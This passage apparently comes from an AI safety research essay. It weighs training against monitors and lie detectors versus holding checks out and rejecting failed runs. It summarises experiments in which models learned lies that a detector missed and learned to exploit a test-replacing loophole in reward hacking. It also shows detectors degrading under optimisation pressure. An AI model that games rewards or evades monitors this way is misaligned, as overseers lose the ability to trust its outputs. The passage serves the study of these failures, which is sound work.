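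| | Good before the test | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Good among those that pass | Runs needed per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test kept out of training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Trained on the test, large benefit | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |
| Trained on the test, small benefit | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 1 |

In the second row, training on the test works better than rejecting runs that fail it, even though the test no longer distinguishes good models from bad. In the third row, training on the test triples the share of good models but still works less well than rejection. The two would work equally well there if the test kept a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 after training.

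The better choice also depends on how many runs a laboratory can do. If it can do only one and must use the result, it gets a good model 10 percent of the time when it holds the test back and 30 percent of the time in the third row. If it can discard failures but must accept its last run regardless, holding the test back gives it a better chance of getting a good model only if it can do at least five runs.

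### Lies that the detector misses

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) showed that training on an imperfect check can make a model either more honest or better at evading the check. They built a set of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and used 5 percent of it to train a detector that reads a model's internal activations. The detector then helped label the remaining answers, with a score of 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a lie it caught and 2 for a lie it missed.

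If the detector catches a share $d$ of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth

$$2(1-d)-d=2-3d.$$

When a detector catches more than a third of lies, a random lie earns less reward on average than the 1 earned for telling the truth. But with a detector that caught 57 percent of lies, where a random lie would have earned an average of 0.29, the trained model lied in 93 percent of its answers, and the detector missed almost all of those lies. Training had favoured the lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95 percent, the model lied in only 8 percent of its answers.

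Even in the bad case, many of the lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would still have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

Those results came from GRPO, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and so has many chances to find a lie that works. Cundy and Gleave also used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. With detectors of realistic accuracy, these models lied less than 25 percent of the time. A strong KL penalty towards an honest starting model also reduced lying under GRPO. Both findings suggest that the danger is greater when training can search more widely. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping another check out of training to see whether the model has adapted to the detector.

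The balance may also change with model size. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. With a detector set to catch 99 percent of lies, undetected lies fell from 34 percent of answers for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14 percent for one with 405 billion. But the detector worked much less well when they trained it on different material. When set to catch 90 percent of lies, the original detector flagged 1.9 percent of one Qwen model's honest answers, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 43 and 67 percent. That cuts the likelihood ratio in the odds formula from 9.8 to 5.7 or 3.3, before the model has adapted at all.

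### Penalising or filtering answers

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, describe an experiment on programming problems that compared two ways of using a detector during training. Qwen3-4B earned 3 points for code that passed the tests and half a point for code that compiled. The loophole was that the model could replace the function that ran the tests. In a first round, published in December 2025, the researchers did three runs per setting, each with 200 steps of 256 answers.

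Before training, the model almost never used the loophole. Every run without a detector had learned it by about step 100, and the trained models used it in 79 percent of their answers to new problems. To remedy this, the researchers tried subtracting 3 points from each answer that the detector flagged and, separately, dropping flagged answers from the update.

With a perfect detector, the models used the loophole in about 0 percent of answers after penalties and 0.9 percent after filtering, and they solved more problems than models trained with no loophole. The researchers also weakened the perfect detector by reversing 10 or 30 percent of its verdicts at random, and tried two realistic detectors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) and a language model acting as judge.

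Penalties prevented the model from learning the loophole more reliably than filtering did. With the probe, none of the three penalty runs learned the loophole, even though the probe was right only about 80 percent of the time during them, while one of the three filtering runs did. With the judge, two of the three filtering runs failed. Across all detectors, four filtering runs and one penalty run ended with the model exploiting the loophole in over 20 percent of its answers. Penalties hurt ordinary programming more, because they also punished honest answers the detector had flagged by mistake. At equal detector accuracy, the filtered models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. With only three runs per setting, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

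The failed penalty run used the detector with 10 percent random errors, and simple arithmetic explains it. Nine exploits in ten lost their 3 points and kept half a point, while the tenth earned the full 3.5:

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8.$$

A wrong program that didn't exploit the loophole received only 0.5, so exploiting it still gave a higher average reward, even if the model learned nothing about the detector. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered that average to −0.1, but it would also have penalized wrongly flagged answers more heavily.

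These results count against the claim that training on a detector is hopeless, but they don't test MacDermott's alternative. Filtering individual answers is still training on the check, because the detector's output determines which answers the model learns from. A test of rejection would train complete runs without the detector, then discard those that failed the check. Here, every run without a detector learned the loophole, so rejection would have left no runs. Training on the check works better in this case because, unlike rejection, it changes the share of training runs that turn out well.

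### Ten seeds, and errors a model can learn

Wong and colleagues drew more cautious conclusions in their 2026 study. They ran every setting ten times, for twice as many steps. When they penalised answers with a probe trained on other kinds of material, or with a judge, the model still learned the loophole in most runs. Detectors with random errors worked at least as well as these realistic ones, even when the realistic ones had been at least as accurate before training.

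A model can learn to exploit a judge's errors only if they follow a pattern, as when the judge is wrong about a particular kind of answer. In these runs, the detectors lost accuracy as training went on, so accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to how a detector will perform once its verdicts affect the reward.

Keeping a judge out of training only partly protected its accuracy. In three of the runs trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, while the accuracy of three other judges kept out of training fell by between 30 and 34 percent. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats this kind of overlap between judges' mistakes as the central issue. A check kept out of training is useful only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the checks used in training. An answer key is much safer than a second judge in this respect, because writing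 style can't make a wrong number correct.

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the detector affected the reward. Weak or infrequent penalties failed to stop the exploit. Stronger penalties suppressed it more often, but when the detector was a probe, they also led the model to adapt more to the probe. Filtering with a probe did not measurably change the activations that the probe reads, though some runs still exploited the loophole in ways the probe had missed from the start.

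### New seeds from the same starting model

The simplest way to redraw a self-rewarded run is to change only the random seed, which works only if the failure depends on the seed. In He and colleagues' experiment with different amounts of data, all three seeds collapsed with 512 problems and none did with 32. The answers that win the early votes come largely from the starting model, which a new seed doesn't change. Runs that collapse whatever the seed belong in the right-hand column of the earlier table.

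Some failures depend on the seed. Near the critical number of problems in Ding's simulations, some runs collapsed while others with identical settings survived. Wong and colleagues found a similar split when they varied the difficulty of their programming problems. Without a detector, all ten runs on the hard problems learned the loophole, but only 60 percent of runs on an easier set did. At a 60 percent failure rate, a developer who trains three runs has a 78 percent chance that at least one will be healthy. Learning the loophole differs from collapsing under a self-generated reward, but the same calculation applies to both.

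After three failures in three runs, a training recipe could still have a success rate as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But if the failures also look alike, with the same shared answer and similar onsets, running another seed is probably a waste of computing.

The test itself is often less of a problem for a self-rewarded run than for a possibly misaligned model, because held-out accuracy measures nearly what the developer wants. A model that has collapsed completely and answers 1 to everything has almost no chance of passing, so the likelihood ratio, the pass rate of good runs divided by that of bad ones, is very large. The ratio is much lower when good and bad runs differ only slightly in accuracy. Suppose a good run ends at 35 percent accuracy and a bad one at 31, and the developer accepts any run that scores at least 33 percent on 174 problems, answered once each. About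 71 percent of good runs and 28 percent of bad ones pass, a ratio of only 2.5. If one run in ten is good, a passing run is good about 22 percent of the time.

When every run collapses, the developer can trust the check but has no run worth accepting. Rejecting runs can't fix that, so the training recipe has to change. One way is to put known answers into the reward. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, a few labelled prompts were enough to prevent the collapse, but labels used this way can no longer serve as the test. Warning signs that don't need labels can lose their value in the same way. In Ding's Transformer, the count of repeated answers stopped being a useful warning once the reward included a bonus for variety.

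### Alarm, adjustment, restart

After an alarm, most developers look at what happened, lower the learning rate or strengthen the KL penalty, and start again, rather than redrawing at random. This breaks MacDermott's second assumption, because the last result influences the next draw.

Restarting a run after an alarm still uses the check far less than training on it does. In one run of the December 2025 experiments, the detector judged 200 × 256, or 51,200, answers, and each verdict could affect the model's parameters. A developer who restarts ten times after a pass/fail alarm has used ten verdicts, each to change a few settings. The developer is unlikely to find a model that exploits the quirks of 174 problems by adjusting a learning rate ten times. The risk grows if the developer reads every score or automates the search, as it does with any reused held-out set.

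Learning from the last failure can also help. If the developer finds the real cause, the next run is more likely to succeed than a random draw. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the odds depend on how much the developer learned and how far back the new run starts. A wrong diagnosis helps little, as with Verma's doubled length limit.

Wong and colleagues tested something close to restarting training with information from failed runs. They trained a probe on answers from three runs that had learned the loophole, then used it to penalise the exploit in new runs. When they repeated the same three seeds, no run learned the loophole, and the activations that the probe reads did not shift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed the exploit, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the probe trained on other material, and the probe became a less reliable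 detector. Because the penalty applied throughout training, it put far more pressure on the check than an ordinary restart would.

Restarting a run with changed settings can hide a collapse by delaying it past the last check. Suppose a developer plans runs of 300 steps, and the first collapses at step 280. If the developer restarts with a KL penalty that delays the collapse by 40 steps, as one did in He and colleagues' experiments, the next run finishes without an alarm because it wouldn't collapse until step 320. The checkpoint from step 300 may be usable, but the recipe isn't safe for a longer run or a larger dataset.

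A developer can test for this by continuing an accepted run well past its planned end. Wong and colleagues extended training from 400 to 800 steps on their easier problems, where fewer runs had learned the loophole. The rate at which models exploited it changed only slightly, so the easier problems had not just delayed the failure past step 400.

### A search that reads every score

A much more intensive version of this loop also held up on new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five AI agents spend up to 48 hours looking for training methods that reduce problems such as deception or flattery in small language models. Each agent could see the scores of earlier methods and build on their code, which is close to the opposite of drawing ideas blindly from a list.

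The winning score was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the maximum inflates it. They therefore tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw, where the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. They also used that benchmark to choose which methods to study further, so they ran a separate audit that played no part in any choice. In the audit, the selected methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.

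The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once, and the benchmarks differed in the source and style of their questions. When the agents optimised only one, the improvement did not generalise. The combined score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and a second model checked their code for attempts to use them.

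The setting differs from self-rewarded training because these agents changed the training method and data, and the benchmarks provided an outside standard throughout. A developer who restarts often can still use the rule that accuracy must not fall on any held-out set. Under that rule, the developer would have rejected the larger model in *PRISM*, which improved on MATH500 but got worse at grade-school problems.
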